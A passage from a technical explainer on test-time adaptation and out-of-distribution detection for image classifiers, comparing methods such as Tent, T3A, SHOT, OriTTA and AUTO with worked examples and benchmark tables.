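Mounsaveng and colleagues attribute this to the high variance of the estimates. Another, more direct reason is that standardising a channel with the statistics of a single image makes its average over that image exactly zero, whatever the image shows. A channel that used to respond strongly to wheels and weakly to fur then has the same average for a bicycle and a dog. Each normalisation layer preserves the pattern within the map but removes the overall strength of the response.

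One remedy is to blend the stored and new statistics:

$$\mu = \alpha\,\mu_{\text{source}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mu_{\text{test}}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \alpha\,\sigma^2_{\text{source}} + (1-\alpha)\,\sigma^2_{\text{test}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$, the half-unknown batch in the example above would have a mean of 2.6 and a deviation of 1.67, putting known inputs at −0.36 and unknown ones at 3.23. This limits the damage from a bad batch but corrects less of a genuine shift. Mounsaveng and colleagues tested a related technique, batch renormalisation, which combines the current batch's statistics with running averages over earlier test batches. It avoided the complete collapse with single images.

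The other remedy is to keep the stored statistics and adapt only the scales and shifts. Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Batch Size Can Be One* for batch-normalised networks that received one image at a time. Tent reached 46.70% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's study, a network of the same design scored 56.49% at this severity without adapting. Keeping the statistics prevents accuracy from collapsing to chance, but the entropy gradient from single images still lowers it.

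Hwang and colleagues' own method, OriTTA, updates the same scales and shifts and reaches 73.38%, so the parameters themselves aren't the cause. OriTTA pulls features towards a fixed target for each class, derived from the frozen classifier before testing begins. It also stores one image per class to limit forgetting, and resets the model if predictions for these images concentrate on a few classes.

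The order of the images matters too. If a camera sees only bicycles for an hour, the channel that responds to wheels has a high mean in every batch, and re-estimation subtracts that mean as though the lighting had caused it. A larger batch doesn't help, because it would also contain only bicycles. Mounsaveng and colleagues found that all three methods they tested on the batch-normalised ResNet-50 lost accuracy as the stream became more grouped by class.

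Gradient updates can also reduce accuracy when the stream is ordered by class. In Hwang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100-C with stored statistics, Tent's accuracy was 25.83% when the classes arrived in random order and 18.18% when they arrived in blocks. The statistics were the same in both cases, so the gradient steps must have caused the difference. During a long run of one class, every step adjusts the shared parameters to that class, without images from other classes to offset the changes.

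It is less clear how long adaptation can safely continue. Guha Majumdar and Saha ran Tent through 256 batches of six alternating corruptions without a reset and found no collapse. When Gaussian noise returned after 160 batches of other corruptions, accuracy was 76.37%, compared with 74.37% the first time. But Hwang and colleagues took one step per image through 15 corruptions of 10,000 images each, or 150,000 steps. Without resets, Tent's average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C fell from 46.70% to 15.66%. Accuracy can also collapse with larger batches. Li and Shelhamer ran Tent through the ImageNet-C corruptions in batches of 64 without a reset, and even with no unknown classes present, it classified only 9.64% of the images correctly, compared with 18.2% for the unadapted network.

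A batch may contain several kinds of distribution shift, for example if a server receives photographs from many cameras. If noise raises a channel's standard deviation and fog lowers it, the standard deviation of the whole batch fits neither the noisy images nor the foggy ones. The learned scale and shift parameters have the same problem, since all images share them.

### Networks with group or layer normalisation

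Many networks don't use batch statistics. Group normalisation divides the channels into groups and computes one mean and variance per group for each image. Layer normalisation, which is standard in vision transformers, computes them over all the features of a single image patch. Both work the same way in training and at test time. They store no statistics to re-estimate, so only their scales and shifts can be adapted.

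Group and layer normalisation standardise each image independently of the rest of the batch, so an image from an unknown class can't change how the network standardises other images. It can still measurably influence later predictions through the gradient. Li and Shelhamer tested SAR, a more robust variant of Tent, on ImageNet-C while raising the share of unknown images from 25% to 75%. Accuracy on known classes fell from 29.63% to 18.42% in a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation and from 35.26% to 28.67% in one with group normalisation. In a vision transformer it stayed between 53% and 56%, but the transformer differs from the ResNets in much more than its normalisation, so this stability can't be attributed to layer normalisation alone.

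*MixTTA* tested Tent on two such networks under the most severe ImageNet-C corruptions, with and without the paper's low-rank mixing across channels. Both networks were about 31.5% accurate without adaptation.

| Stream | ResNet-50 (group), Tent | With mixing | Transformer (layer), Tent | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 28.8% | 32.4% | 51.2% | 55.2% |
| One class at a time | 24.5% | 30.0% | 52.3% | 53.6% |
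| Batches of one | 23.9% | 30.2% | 51.0% | 54.8% |
| Mixed corruptions | 14.1% | 10.5% | 16.2% | 26.9% |

Single images and class order hardly affect Tent on the transformer, so these problems aren't inherent in updating scales and shifts. But Tent made the group-normalised ResNet less accurate even when the images came in random order. Much of that loss comes from a few corruptions. On fog, the ResNet's accuracy fell from 34.0% to 3.5%, and when Hwang and colleagues repeated the fog test 100 times with single images, accuracy with Tent ended below 5% every time.

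Mixed corruptions halved the accuracy of both networks. Neither network uses batch statistics that the mixture could contaminate, so the gradient steps alone must have caused the drop. Mixing across channels recovered some of the transformer's lost accuracy, but not enough to match the unadapted network, and it reduced the ResNet's accuracy further.

The transformer's advantage also depends on the type of shift. On ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings of the ImageNet classes, Tent cut the transformer's accuracy from 18.2% to 8.8% but slightly raised the group-normalised ResNet's, from 29.2% to 30.8%.

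The choice of which normalisation layers to update also affects accuracy. *MixTTA* tests DeYO, a later entropy-based method that normally updates 27,648 parameters in the transformer. At 3,072 per block, that corresponds to the normalisation layers of nine of the twelve blocks. Extending the update to all twelve lowered DeYO's accuracy from 63.8% to 62.1%, and that of a similar method, ReCAP, from 64.0% to 62.4%. *MixTTA* suggests that updates to the deeper layers are less stable. Its measurements show that corruption disturbs the correlations between channels most in the early layers, so it adds mixing only to the first five blocks.

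Giving each layer too much freedom can also reduce accuracy. Tent with mixing was most accurate at rank 4 (55.2%) and slightly less accurate at ranks 1 and 16. When a full matrix replaced the scales, allowing each channel to depend on all the others, accuracy fell to 0.1%, even though the update was still linear within each layer.

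## Updating the classifier head

Updating the normalisation layers changes the features that reach the classifier head. Updating the head leaves every feature as it was and changes only how the network turns features into class scores. The head computes the logits as

$$f(x) = Wh + b$$

where $h$ is the feature vector, $w_k$ is the row of $W$ for class $k$, and $b$ holds one constant per class. The network prefers class $i$ to class $j$ when $(w_i - w_j)\cdot h + b_i - b_j$ is positive, so a head update moves flat boundaries through a fixed cloud of points. If blur shifts all bicycles in the same direction, the boundaries can follow them. If blur gives a bicycle the same features as a motorcycle, no linear head can tell the two apart.

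Updating only the classifier head can improve accuracy substantially, even when the features are frozen. Iwasawa and Matsuo (2021), in *Test-Time Classifier Adjustment Module for Model-Agnostic Domain Generalization*, tested this on VLCS, which combines four photograph collections that share five classes. A model trained on three collections was 72.5% accurate on the fourth. Retraining only its head on labelled images from the fourth raised this to 82.9%, and retraining the whole network raised it to 84.7%. The gain varied between data sets and should be much smaller without labels.

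### T3A step by step

Iwasawa and Matsuo's own method, T3A, replaces the class weights with averages of test features. It computes no gradient:

1. For each class, start a store that contains only the trained weight vector, scaled to length 1.
2. Compute the features of each incoming image and scale them to length 1 as well.
3. Classify the image with the original head, and add its features to the store of the predicted class.
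4. In each store, keep only the $M$ entries whose predictions have the lowest entropy.
5. Average each store to get a new template $c_k$ for class $k$.
6. Predict the class with the largest product $h \cdot c_k$.

Suppose there are two features, with bicycle weights (1, 0) and motorcycle weights (0, 1), and $M$ is 4. Three blurred bicycles arrive at (0.8, 0.6) and three motorcycles at (0, 1). The original head classifies all six correctly, so the bicycle template moves to (0.85, 0.45) and the motorcycle template stays at (0, 1). A more heavily blurred bicycle then arrives at (0.6, 0.8). The original head scores it 0.6 for bicycle and 0.8 for motorcycle, so T3A adds it to the motorcycle store, but the entropy filter immediately removes it because it is the least certain of the five entries. The new templates score it 0.87 for bicycle and 0.80 for motorcycle, so T3A classifies it correctly.

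T3A always uses the original head to assign images to stores, so a bad template can't cause further wrong assignments. Wrong entries can still accumulate if the original head is confident about them.

In 2021, Iwasawa and Matsuo tested T3A on VLCS, PACS and two similar collections. T3A raised the average accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 68.6% to 70.1%, and also raised the average for all ten networks in a second test. Minimising entropy by gradient descent on the same head lowered the ResNet-50's average to 67.6%, consistent with Tent's finding that updating the last layer eventually did harm. Adapting the head can therefore help even where entropy minimisation on it fails.

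### How T3A compares now

T3A does less well on corrupted images. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Self-Training with Nearest Neighbor Information*, Jang, Chung and Chung (2022) measured an error of 26.68% for T3A on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 29.14% without adaptation and 13.95% for Tent. Their successor to T3A, TAST, keeps the feature extractor frozen but trains small modules on top of it, using the predictions for similar stored images as labels. Its error was 26.61%, while a version that updates the batch-normalisation layers instead reached 13.08%. Both versions get their labels in a similar way, so the choice of parameters to update seems to matter a great deal here, although re-estimated normalisation statistics may account for much of the difference.

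T3A has had mixed results in more recent tests on ImageNet. *ZOTTA* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Tent on a vision transformer and a group-normalised ResNet-50, neither of which has batch statistics to update.

| Test | Network | Unadapted | T3A | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Transformer | 55.5% | 56.9% | 59.6% |
| ImageNet-C | ResNet-50 | 31.3% | 30.9% | 31.4% |
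| ImageNet-R | Transformer | 59.5% | 58.0% | 63.9% |
| ImageNet-R | ResNet-50 | 40.2% | 37.0% | 40.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Transformer | 44.9% | 47.6% | 49.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | ResNet-50 | 28.1% | 30.7% | 28.2% |

T3A improved both networks on sketches but made both worse on artistic renditions. Its best result relative to Tent was on sketches with the ResNet. On ImageNet-C with the transformer, DeYO, which updates normalisation layers, reached 68.2%, far higher than T3A or Tent.

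One weakness of T3A is that it has to estimate a separate average for every class. In *NEO*, Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues (2025) gave each method 512 images per corruption from ImageNet-C, about one image for every two classes. T3A's accuracy was 55.2%, slightly below the 55.6% of the unadapted transformer. Their method, NEO, estimates a single average $\mu$ over the features of all test images and subtracts it from those features before they reach the unchanged head. It reached 59.2%. On images with reduced contrast, NEO raised accuracy from 32.6% to 58.2%, while T3A lowered it to 27.5%.

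NEO counts as a head update too, because

$$W(h - \mu) + b = Wh + (b - W\mu)$$

Subtracting the average has the same effect as changing one constant per class. This more restricted change to the head did better than T3A in this test, so T3A was not limited by leaving the features unchanged.

T3A raised accuracy more on a task with only two classes. On Camelyon17, a set of microscope images with or without tumour tissue, *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) reports accuracies of 62.31% without adaptation, 69.96% with T3A and 83.01% with TAST. In the same comparison, T3A made almost no difference on ImageNet-R.

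T3A's benefit can shrink with long use. *Test-Time Model Adaptation for Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) tested it over ten rounds of ImageNet-C on a ResNet-50 with 8-bit weights and activations. Accuracy fell from 30.3% in the first round to 26.9% in the tenth. The entropy filter may contribute, because it can keep a confident entry from an earlier corruption indefinitely.

### Why the head is a weak lever for rejecting unknown classes

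All of these tests measure accuracy on known classes. To reject a violin, an update has to lower the network's confidence on the violin more than on bicycles. The following argument is derived from the loss, not from published experiments.

With $K$ classes, the outlier exposure loss on a suspected unknown input is

$$L = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k$$

It is lowest when every class has probability $1/K$. Write $p$ for the vector of predicted probabilities and $u$ for the uniform vector, whose entries are all $1/K$. The gradient with respect to the logits is $p - u$, and the chain rule gives

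$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = (p-u)h^\top$$

One step of size $\eta$ on this input changes the logits of another input, with features $h'$, by

$$\Delta f(x') = -\eta\,(h \cdot h')\,(p-u)$$

If the step also updates the constants $b$, the factor $h \cdot h'$ becomes $h \cdot h' + 1$.

In a ResNet, the pooled features are averages of ReLU outputs. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so none of the features can be negative, and neither can $h \cdot h'$. If the network mistakes the violin for a bicycle, a step that lowers the violin's bicycle score also lowers the bicycle score of a real bicycle whenever the two images share an active feature, and never raises it.

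Take three classes (bicycle, dog and cup) and three features, with weights (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) and no constants. The violin has features (2, 1, 1), so its logits are also (2, 1, 1) and its probabilities are (0.576, 0.212, 0.212). Subtracting one third from each gives $p - u$ = (0.243, −0.121, −0.121). One step with $\eta = 0.1$ has these effects:

| Image | Features | $h \cdot h'$ | Top probability before | After |
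|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violin | (2, 1, 1) | 6 | 57.6% | 52.2% |
| Bicycle | (4, 1, 0) | 9 | 93.6% | 91.4% |
| Dog | (1, 4, 0) | 6 | 93.6% | 94.5% |

The bicycle's top logit falls by 0.22 and the violin's by 0.15, because the bicycle has the larger product with the violin's features. The bicycle's probability falls less than the violin's only because the softmax is nearly flat at high confidence. The dog's probability rises slightly because the step lowers the competing bicycle score and raises the dog score. A single outlier therefore lowers confidence only for the class it resembles.

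Over many outliers, these gains and losses partly cancel. Suppose the network mistakes equal numbers of outliers for each class, always with the same confidence. For a given known input, let $a$ be the average of $h \cdot h'$ over outliers mistaken for the input's class, and $b$ the average over the rest. In total, the steps shrink the correct class's lead in proportion to $a - b$. The network usually mistakes an outlier for a class because the outlier's features resemble that class, so $a$ will tend to exceed $b$, and the network then becomes less confident on known inputs of every class.

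The head can still lower confidence in violins with little effect on known images if violins activate some features that known images leave near zero, because $h \cdot h'$ is then small. A second loss on known examples can help the head find such features. But a head update needs this difference to exist already, whereas an update to the feature layers can create or enlarge it. The argument is also weaker for transformers. Hwang and colleagues note that layer normalisation shifts the features by its learned parameters, and these features can be negative.

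### SHOT: freezing the head

SHOT does the opposite, training the feature extractor and keeping the head fixed. Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, wanted the features of new images to match those of the training images, but no longer had the training data to compare them with. They reasoned that the trained head still encodes information about how the training features were distributed. If the new images had features like the old ones, the head would classify each image confidently, and its predictions across the whole set would include every class.

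SHOT's loss rewards both properties:

$$L_{\text{IM}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n H(p_n) + \sum_k \bar p_k \log \bar p_k$$

where $N$ is the number of images, $p_n$ is the prediction for image $n$, and $\bar p$ is the average prediction. The first term is the entropy that Tent minimises. The second is lowest when the average prediction is uniform, which rules out the trivial solution of putting every image in one class.

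Confident predictions can still be wrong, so SHOT adds a loss based on estimated labels. For each class, it averages the features of the new images, weighting each image by its predicted probability of belonging to that class. It then labels every image by the nearest average, recomputes the averages and labels once, and trains the feature extractor to predict those labels while keeping the old class weights fixed. T3A also averages test features by class, but it adjusts the class weights to fit the features instead.

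SHOT was designed for offline use, with repeated passes over a complete set of unlabelled images. On Office-Home, which has 65 kinds of object in four visual styles, it reached 71.8% accuracy, compared with 67.6% for the best earlier method. Online results vary much more. Iwasawa and Matsuo adapted a batch-normalised ResNet-50 with SHOT in a single pass:

| Data set | Unadapted | SHOT | T3A |
|---|---|---|---|
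| VLCS | 74.3% | 61.6% | 76.0% |
| PACS | 84.1% | 84.8% | 85.1% |
| Office-Home | 66.9% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| TerraIncognita | 45.8% | 34.6% | 44.6% |

TerraIncognita consists of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, and some species appear far more often than others. SHOT favours predictions spread equally across classes, which may explain its large loss there. On CIFAR-10-C, where the classes are equally common, Jang and colleagues measured an error of 15.32% for online SHOT and 26.68% for T3A.

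Freezing the classifier head doesn't protect against inputs from unknown classes. SHOT freezes the head, but its standard loss pulls the features of every image towards one of the known classes, even when the image shows a violin and the model has no violin class.

### Fixed targets from the frozen head

Hwang and colleagues' OriTTA updates only normalisation layers but uses the frozen head to set targets for the features. Corruption shifts the features but doesn't change the head's decision boundaries, so those boundaries can provide targets that don't depend on the test images.

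Before testing begins, OriTTA creates one synthetic image per class by adjusting random pixels until the network assigns them to that class. It then chooses a new origin $\omega$, a point near the average features of these images at which the class scores are as close to each other as possible. The target for class $c$ is

$$\mu_c = \omega + s\,\frac{w_c - \bar w}{\lVert w_c - \bar w \rVert}$$

where $\bar w$ is the average of the class weights and $s$ is the median distance of the synthetic images' features from $\omega$, ignoring directions that don't affect the class probabilities. Subtracting $\bar w$ removes a part of the weights that raises or lowers all logits together and so never affects a prediction.

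During testing, an image contributes to the loss only if its features lie within a cone around the direction of its predicted class and are among the closest to that class's target. On CIFAR-100, using the new origin and removing irrelevant directions raised the share of synthetic images inside their own class's cone from 47% to 99%.

On ImageNet-C, with a group-normalised ResNet-50 and one image at a time, OriTTA reached 49.59% accuracy when the model was reset before each corruption. ReCAP, the best of the other methods, reached 46.86%, and Tent reached 24.11%. Without resets between corruptions, OriTTA reached 40.81% and the next best method 27.28%. OriTTA also uses stored images and resets itself when it detects a collapse, so these margins can't be attributed to the targets alone. The corruption tests contained only known classes, so they don't show whether the cones would exclude images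 from unknown classes.

### Choosing among several heads

*Hierarchical Adaptive networks with Task vectors for Test-Time Adaptation* (Ambekar, Hasny and colleagues, 2025) introduces Hi-Vec, which gives the network several linear heads. The first uses only 8 features, the next 16, and so on up to the full 512 in a ResNet-18. All the heads must be trained together with the feature extractor, so Hi-Vec can't simply be added to an existing classifier.

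For each test batch, Hi-Vec computes the gradient of the entropy loss for every head and selects the head with the smallest gradient, on the grounds that it needs the least adjustment. It then measures how well the other heads' predictions agree with those of the selected head. If agreement is low, it treats the batch as unreliable and makes predictions without updating any parameters. Otherwise, it updates the selected head and the feature extractor, then merges the selected head's new weights into similar heads.

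The selection rule has a weakness that follows from the entropy formula. For a single image, the gradient is zero both when the prediction is completely confident and when all classes are equally likely. A small gradient can therefore mean either that a head suits the image or that the head can't classify it at all. The weight gradient is also proportional to the length of the feature vector, which favours heads that use fewer features.

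Ambekar and colleagues combined Hi-Vec with existing methods on corrupted images mixed with unknown ones. One was STAMP, which learns from a memory of reliable test images. These are four of their results:

| Method | Known images | Unknown images | Accuracy without → with Hi-Vec | AUROC without → with Hi-Vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAMP | CIFAR-10-C | Noise | 77.9% → 83.6% | 83.2% → 91.4% |
| STAMP | CIFAR-100-C | Noise | 57.9% → 58.2% | 98.4% → 89.6% |
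| SAR | CIFAR-10-C | House numbers | 78.7% → 82.5% | 75.3% → 73.3% |
| SAR | CIFAR-10-C | TinyImageNet | 79.0% → 83.0% | 72.9% → 69.7% |

Accuracy on known images rose in all four cases, but AUROC for detecting unknown images fell in three. The feature extractor also changed, and the original training differed, so neither effect can be attributed to the heads alone.

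## Updating the last feature block: the AUTO method

Unlike updating the head, updating the last feature block can widen a small difference between the features of known and unknown images. AUTO does this by training the block on test images that seem to belong to no known class. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) traces such adaptive detectors to a theoretical result that detecting unknown inputs can be difficult when a method has only known data to learn from. AUTO gets its additional data from the test stream.

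### One image at a time

AUTO starts with a frozen copy of the trained network, one labelled training image per class (1,000 images for ImageNet), and the mean and standard deviation of the network's confidence on training images. It therefore learns from training data as well as unlabelled test inputs.

For each test image, Yang and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Pass the image through the current network and record the predicted class and the maximum-softmax score.
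2. If the score is above an inner margin, store the image as the example of its predicted class, replacing the previous one. The weights don't change.
3. If the score is below a lower, outer margin, treat the image as a pseudo-outlier. Take $T = 2$ gradient steps on the last feature block, using this image and the stored examples, and then lower the outer margin.
4. If the score lies between the margins, do nothing.

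The steps use plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001, the same rate as in the last epoch of training. AUTO keeps every change.

### The filter

The two margins come from the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the training confidences:

$$m_{\text{in}} = \mu + k_1\sigma, \qquad m_{\text{out}} = \mu - k_2\sigma$$

For the ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, the mean is 0.9977 and the deviation 0.0111. With $k_1 = 0$ and $k_2 = 3$, the inner margin equals the mean and the outer margin is 0.9977 − 3 × 0.0111 = 0.9644. An image with a score of 0.95 starts out as a pseudo-outlier, even though the network gives one class a 95% probability.

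The margins are this high because the network has learned the training images almost perfectly. It is less confident on test images, and classifies only 77.51% of them correctly, so the first pseudo-outliers include ordinary photographs of known classes. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured a similar effect in detectors that don't adapt. Thresholds set on training data to flag 10% of known inputs as unknown flagged 19.4% of them at test time.

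AUTO corrects for this by moving the outer margin. After $M$ pseudo-outliers, a new one with score $S$ changes the margin to

$$m_{\text{out}} \leftarrow \frac{M\,m_{\text{out}} + S}{M+1}$$

The inner margin stays fixed. Suppose the first four pseudo-outliers have these scores:

| Score | Outer margin before | Outer margin after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9644 | 0.95 |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.875 |
| 0.59 | 0.875 | 0.78 |
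| 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.66 |

Another image with a score of 0.95 would no longer trigger an update. Yang and colleagues lower the margin because training on outliers reduces the network's confidence on every image, so a fixed margin would flag more and more known images.

Only scores below the margin enter the average, so the margin can never rise. The first pseudo-outlier also has a great deal of influence, because with $M = 0$ its score replaces the starting margin completely. A first score of 0.30 would therefore keep the margin at or below 0.30 from then on. The hundredth pseudo-outlier's score has a weight of only one hundredth.

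This may explain why the starting margin hardly matters on CIFAR-100. With $k_2 = 0$, the outer margin starts at 0.9977 instead of 0.9644, and FPR95 on a set of texture photographs is 18.00% instead of 18.07%. Estimating the mean and deviation from 100 training images instead of 50,000 gives a starting margin of 0.9913, and FPR95 on Places365 rises only from 46.27% to 47.03%.

### The three losses

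Each gradient step lowers the total

$$L = L_{\text{ID}} + L_{\text{OE}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{SC}}$$

$L_{\text{ID}}$ is the average cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, over the stored examples, where $y$ is the training label for an original example and the predicted class for a test image that has replaced one. It keeps the network confident on known classes. $L_{\text{OE}}$ is the outlier exposure loss, which pushes the 100 class probabilities for the pseudo-outlier towards 1% each. If the network assigns an image of a violin a 95% probability of being a bicycle, the gradient of this loss is 0.94 for the bicycle logit and about −0.01 for each of the others, so the loss mainly lowers the bicycle logit.

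$L_{\text{SC}}$ is the consistency loss. It compares the class $y^t$ that the updated network predicts for the pseudo-outlier with the class $y^0$ that the frozen copy predicts:

$$L_{\text{SC}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } y^t = y^0 \\ p_{y^t} - p_{y^0} + \phi & \text{if } y^t \neq y^0 \end{cases}$$

Both probabilities come from the updated network, and $\phi$ is 0.2. Suppose the filter has wrongly flagged a real bicycle. The frozen copy predicts "bicycle", but the updated network now gives "motorcycle" 50% and "bicycle" 30%. The loss is 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.4, and its gradient raises the probability of "bicycle" relative to "motorcycle" until "bicycle" leads again.

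The consistency loss is compatible with outlier exposure because it depends only on which class ranks first. A prediction with 1.1% for "bicycle" and slightly less for every other class satisfies both almost perfectly, so the model can become less confident about a wrongly flagged image and still classify it correctly.

In the published formula, $\phi$ is a constant added to the loss, so it disappears from the gradient and can't affect the updates. Yang and colleagues nevertheless tuned $\phi$ and warn against making it too large. Any effect they measured must come from random variation or from a difference between the formula and their code.

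The published pseudocode differs from the formulas in other ways. It sums the cross-entropies of the stored examples instead of averaging them, which would multiply their weight by 100 on CIFAR-100 and by 1,000 on ImageNet. It also omits the factor of 0.1 and updates all the network's parameters rather than just the last block. Anyone reimplementing AUTO has to choose which version to follow, and the change in the stored examples' weight could greatly affect the results.

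### How a step on the last block affects other images

With a head update, a step on one image changes the logits of another in proportion to $h \cdot h'$, a single number that is never negative in a ResNet. The corresponding formula for the last block follows from the chain rule. If $\theta$ stands for the block's parameters, one small outlier exposure step on an image $x$ changes the logits of another image $x'$ by approximately

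$$\Delta f(x') \approx -\eta\, W\, G(x', x)\, W^\top (p - u), \qquad G(x', x) = \frac{\partial h'}{\partial \theta} \left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top}$$

where $W$ is the frozen head, $p$ the prediction for $x$ and $u$ the uniform vector. In a ResNet-34, $G$ is a 512×512 matrix instead of a single number. A step that lowers the violin's bicycle score may therefore lower a real bicycle's score slightly, leave it alone or raise it, depending on which filters the two images activate inside the block.

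This freedom doesn't guarantee that the step will spare the bicycle. The stored examples have to supply that constraint. Also, if two images produce identical outputs from block 3, no change to block 4 can make its outputs for them differ.

### What each loss contributes

Yang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-100 with parts of the loss removed and averaged the results over six sets of unknown images. Without updates, the ResNet-34 had an FPR95 of 82.65% with the energy score and an ID accuracy of 77.51%.

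| Losses used | FPR95 | AUROC | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored examples only | 79.89% | 76.34% | 77.50% |
| Outlier exposure only | 60.26% | 79.36% | 65.92% |
| Both | 12.54% | 97.12% | 77.55% |
| Both, with consistency | 11.85% | 97.36% | 77.90% |

Training on the stored examples alone lowers FPR95 by about 3 percentage points and outlier exposure alone lowers it by about 22, but together they lower it by 70. With outlier exposure alone, nothing in the loss keeps confidence high on known images, so their scores fall along with those of unknown images. Adding the stored examples keeps the known scores high, so they are essential for detection as well as for preventing forgetting.

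The consistency loss is credited with a gain of only 0.35 points in accuracy, which may be noise. In another test, Yang and colleagues changed only the score used for detection. ID accuracy was 77.90% with the energy score, 77.87% with the largest logit and 77.16% with maximum softmax. A score used only to rank images can't change their predicted classes. So unless the filter also used the new score, accuracy varied by 0.74 points between otherwise identical runs, about twice the gain credited to the consistency loss.

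Most of the improvement comes from the first gradient step. On the texture photographs, FPR95 fell from 78.55% without updates to 22.52% with one step per pseudo-outlier, 19.11% with two and 19.22% with five. On Places365, it fell from 81.50% to 51.34% with one step, 47.53% with two and 45.82% with five.

### Results on CIFAR and ImageNet

AUTO's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 averages 11.85% but varies widely between test sets, with 0.74% on LSUN-Resize, 1.52% on iSUN and 46.27% on Places365. All three contain photographs of scenes, so their subject matter is unlikely to explain the gap. AUTO may have learned to recognise traces of resizing in the first two, which would be little help in detecting unknown objects in ordinary photographs.

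On CIFAR-10, where the unadapted network is already a better detector, AUTO reached 6.47%. A network trained in advance with an energy loss on a large collection of other images did better, at 2.93%. On CIFAR-100, the same kind of training reached only 53.02%. POEM, the best of the methods trained on extra images, reached 19.78% but lost eight points of ID accuracy. Learning from the actual unknown inputs seems to help most when there are many known classes to confuse them with.

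For ImageNet, Yang and colleagues used four sets of unknown images: scenes from SUN and Places, textures, and plants from iNaturalist. These are the averages for AUTO and some of the methods they compared it with:

| Network | Method | FPR95 | AUROC | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Maximum softmax | 64.74% | 82.82% | 76.12% |
| ResNet-50 | ReAct | 30.76% | 93.27% | 74.82% |
| ResNet-50 | ReAct with DICE | 28.57% | 93.30% | 67.01% |
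| ResNet-50 | AUTO | 13.47% | 96.62% | 73.38% |
| ViT-B/16 | Maximum softmax | 62.59% | 83.24% | 78.01% |
| ViT-B/16 | KNN | 38.38% | 91.71% | 78.01% |
| ViT-B/16 | NPOS | 37.36% | 91.73% | 79.55% |
| ViT-B/16 | AUTO | 19.54% | 95.78% | 79.45% |

DICE removes most of the head's weights, KNN scores an image by its distance to stored training features, and NPOS trains the network with artificial outliers. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer.

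AUTO halved the ResNet-50's FPR95 compared with the best other method. It also lowered ID accuracy by 2.74 points, or about 1,370 more errors on the 50,000 test photographs, which Yang and colleagues consider acceptable. KNN did better on textures, where its FPR95 with the ResNet-50 was 11.26% and AUTO's was 19.11%.

The comparison also favours AUTO because the other methods in the table never learn from the unknown images in the test. It shows how much access to those images helps, but not that AUTO uses them better than another adaptive method would.

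The transformer result depends on $k_2$, which mattered little on CIFAR-100. The table uses $k_2 = 0$ for the transformer, so any image below the mean training confidence starts as a pseudo-outlier. On textures this gave an FPR95 of 27.71%. With $k_2 = 1$ it was 48.68%, worse than KNN's 41.12%, and with $k_2 = 3$ it was 53.14%. This may be because the transformer's confidence varies more between training images. If the mean were 0.80 and the deviation 0.20, $k_2 = 3$ would put the outer margin at 0.20, and few unknown images would fall below it.

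Yang and colleagues describe choosing $k_1$ and $k_2$ on one set of unknown images and testing on another. For the transformer, however, they show the choice only on textures, and 27.71% is also the texture result included in the ImageNet average. Anyone using AUTO on a new network would need some examples of unknown inputs to choose $k_2$, or would risk a much weaker detector.

### What counts as the last block

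Yang and colleagues chose the last block after comparing it with other parts of a ResNet-34, where it is block 4 and holds 61.5% of the parameters. They don't define the last block for their other networks. A ResNet-50 also has four blocks, so its last block is fairly clearly block 4, which has 14,964,736 of the network's 25,557,032 parameters (58.6%).

WideResNet-40-2, the second CIFAR network, has only three groups of layers, and the third would contain about 1.71 million of the network's 2.26 million parameters, or 76%. AUTO performed less well on this network, reaching an FPR95 of 17.55% on CIFAR-100 while ID accuracy fell from 75.84% to 73.71%.

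The term is most ambiguous for the transformer, which has twelve blocks of equal size. The twelfth alone has 7,087,872 parameters, about 8% of the network, while the last three, a quarter of the depth, have about 25%. If AUTO updated only the twelfth, its success would show that a much smaller update can be enough. The transformer result therefore supports updating late layers in general, but it doesn't show how many to update.

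How AUTO handles the normalisation statistics inside the block is also unclear. It presumably keeps the stored ones, because it classifies images one at a time and new statistics would be unreliable.

### The share of unknown inputs

In the main CIFAR tests, half of the images belong to unknown classes, far more than most deployed systems are likely to see. Yang and colleagues varied this share with the ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100 and reported FPR95:

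| Share of unknown inputs | Textures | Places365 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.86% | 77.80% |
| 30% | 23.05% | 52.87% |
| 50% | 19.11% | 47.54% |
| 70% | 16.49% | 46.34% |
| 90% | 23.50% | 42.12% |

When 10% of the images were unknown, AUTO barely improved on the 81.50% that the network scored on Places365 without updates. One reason is that when unknown images are rare, a larger share of the pseudo-outliers are known images. Suppose the filter flags 60% of unknown images and 20% of known ones. If half the stream is unknown, three quarters of the pseudo-outliers are unknown. If a tenth of the stream is unknown, only a quarter of them are, and AUTO mostly trains the network to be less confident on known images.

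A smaller share of unknown images also gives AUTO fewer chances to learn. With 10,000 known test images, a 10% share is only about 1,100 unknown ones. The ImageNet tests suggest that the number of unknown images may matter more than their share. Yang and colleagues list 50,000 known images for those tests but at most 10,000 unknown ones per set. If they used all of them, unknown images made up at most a sixth of each stream, and AUTO still worked well.

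The same paper also reports an average FPR95 of 13.14% for AUTO over all six sets, with the share of known inputs labelled as 90%. This conflicts with the table, whose figures for textures and Places365 would put the average at 20.4% even if AUTO's FPR95 were zero on the other four sets. A reversed label could explain the conflict, since the figures for 90% unknown inputs are compatible with 13.14%.

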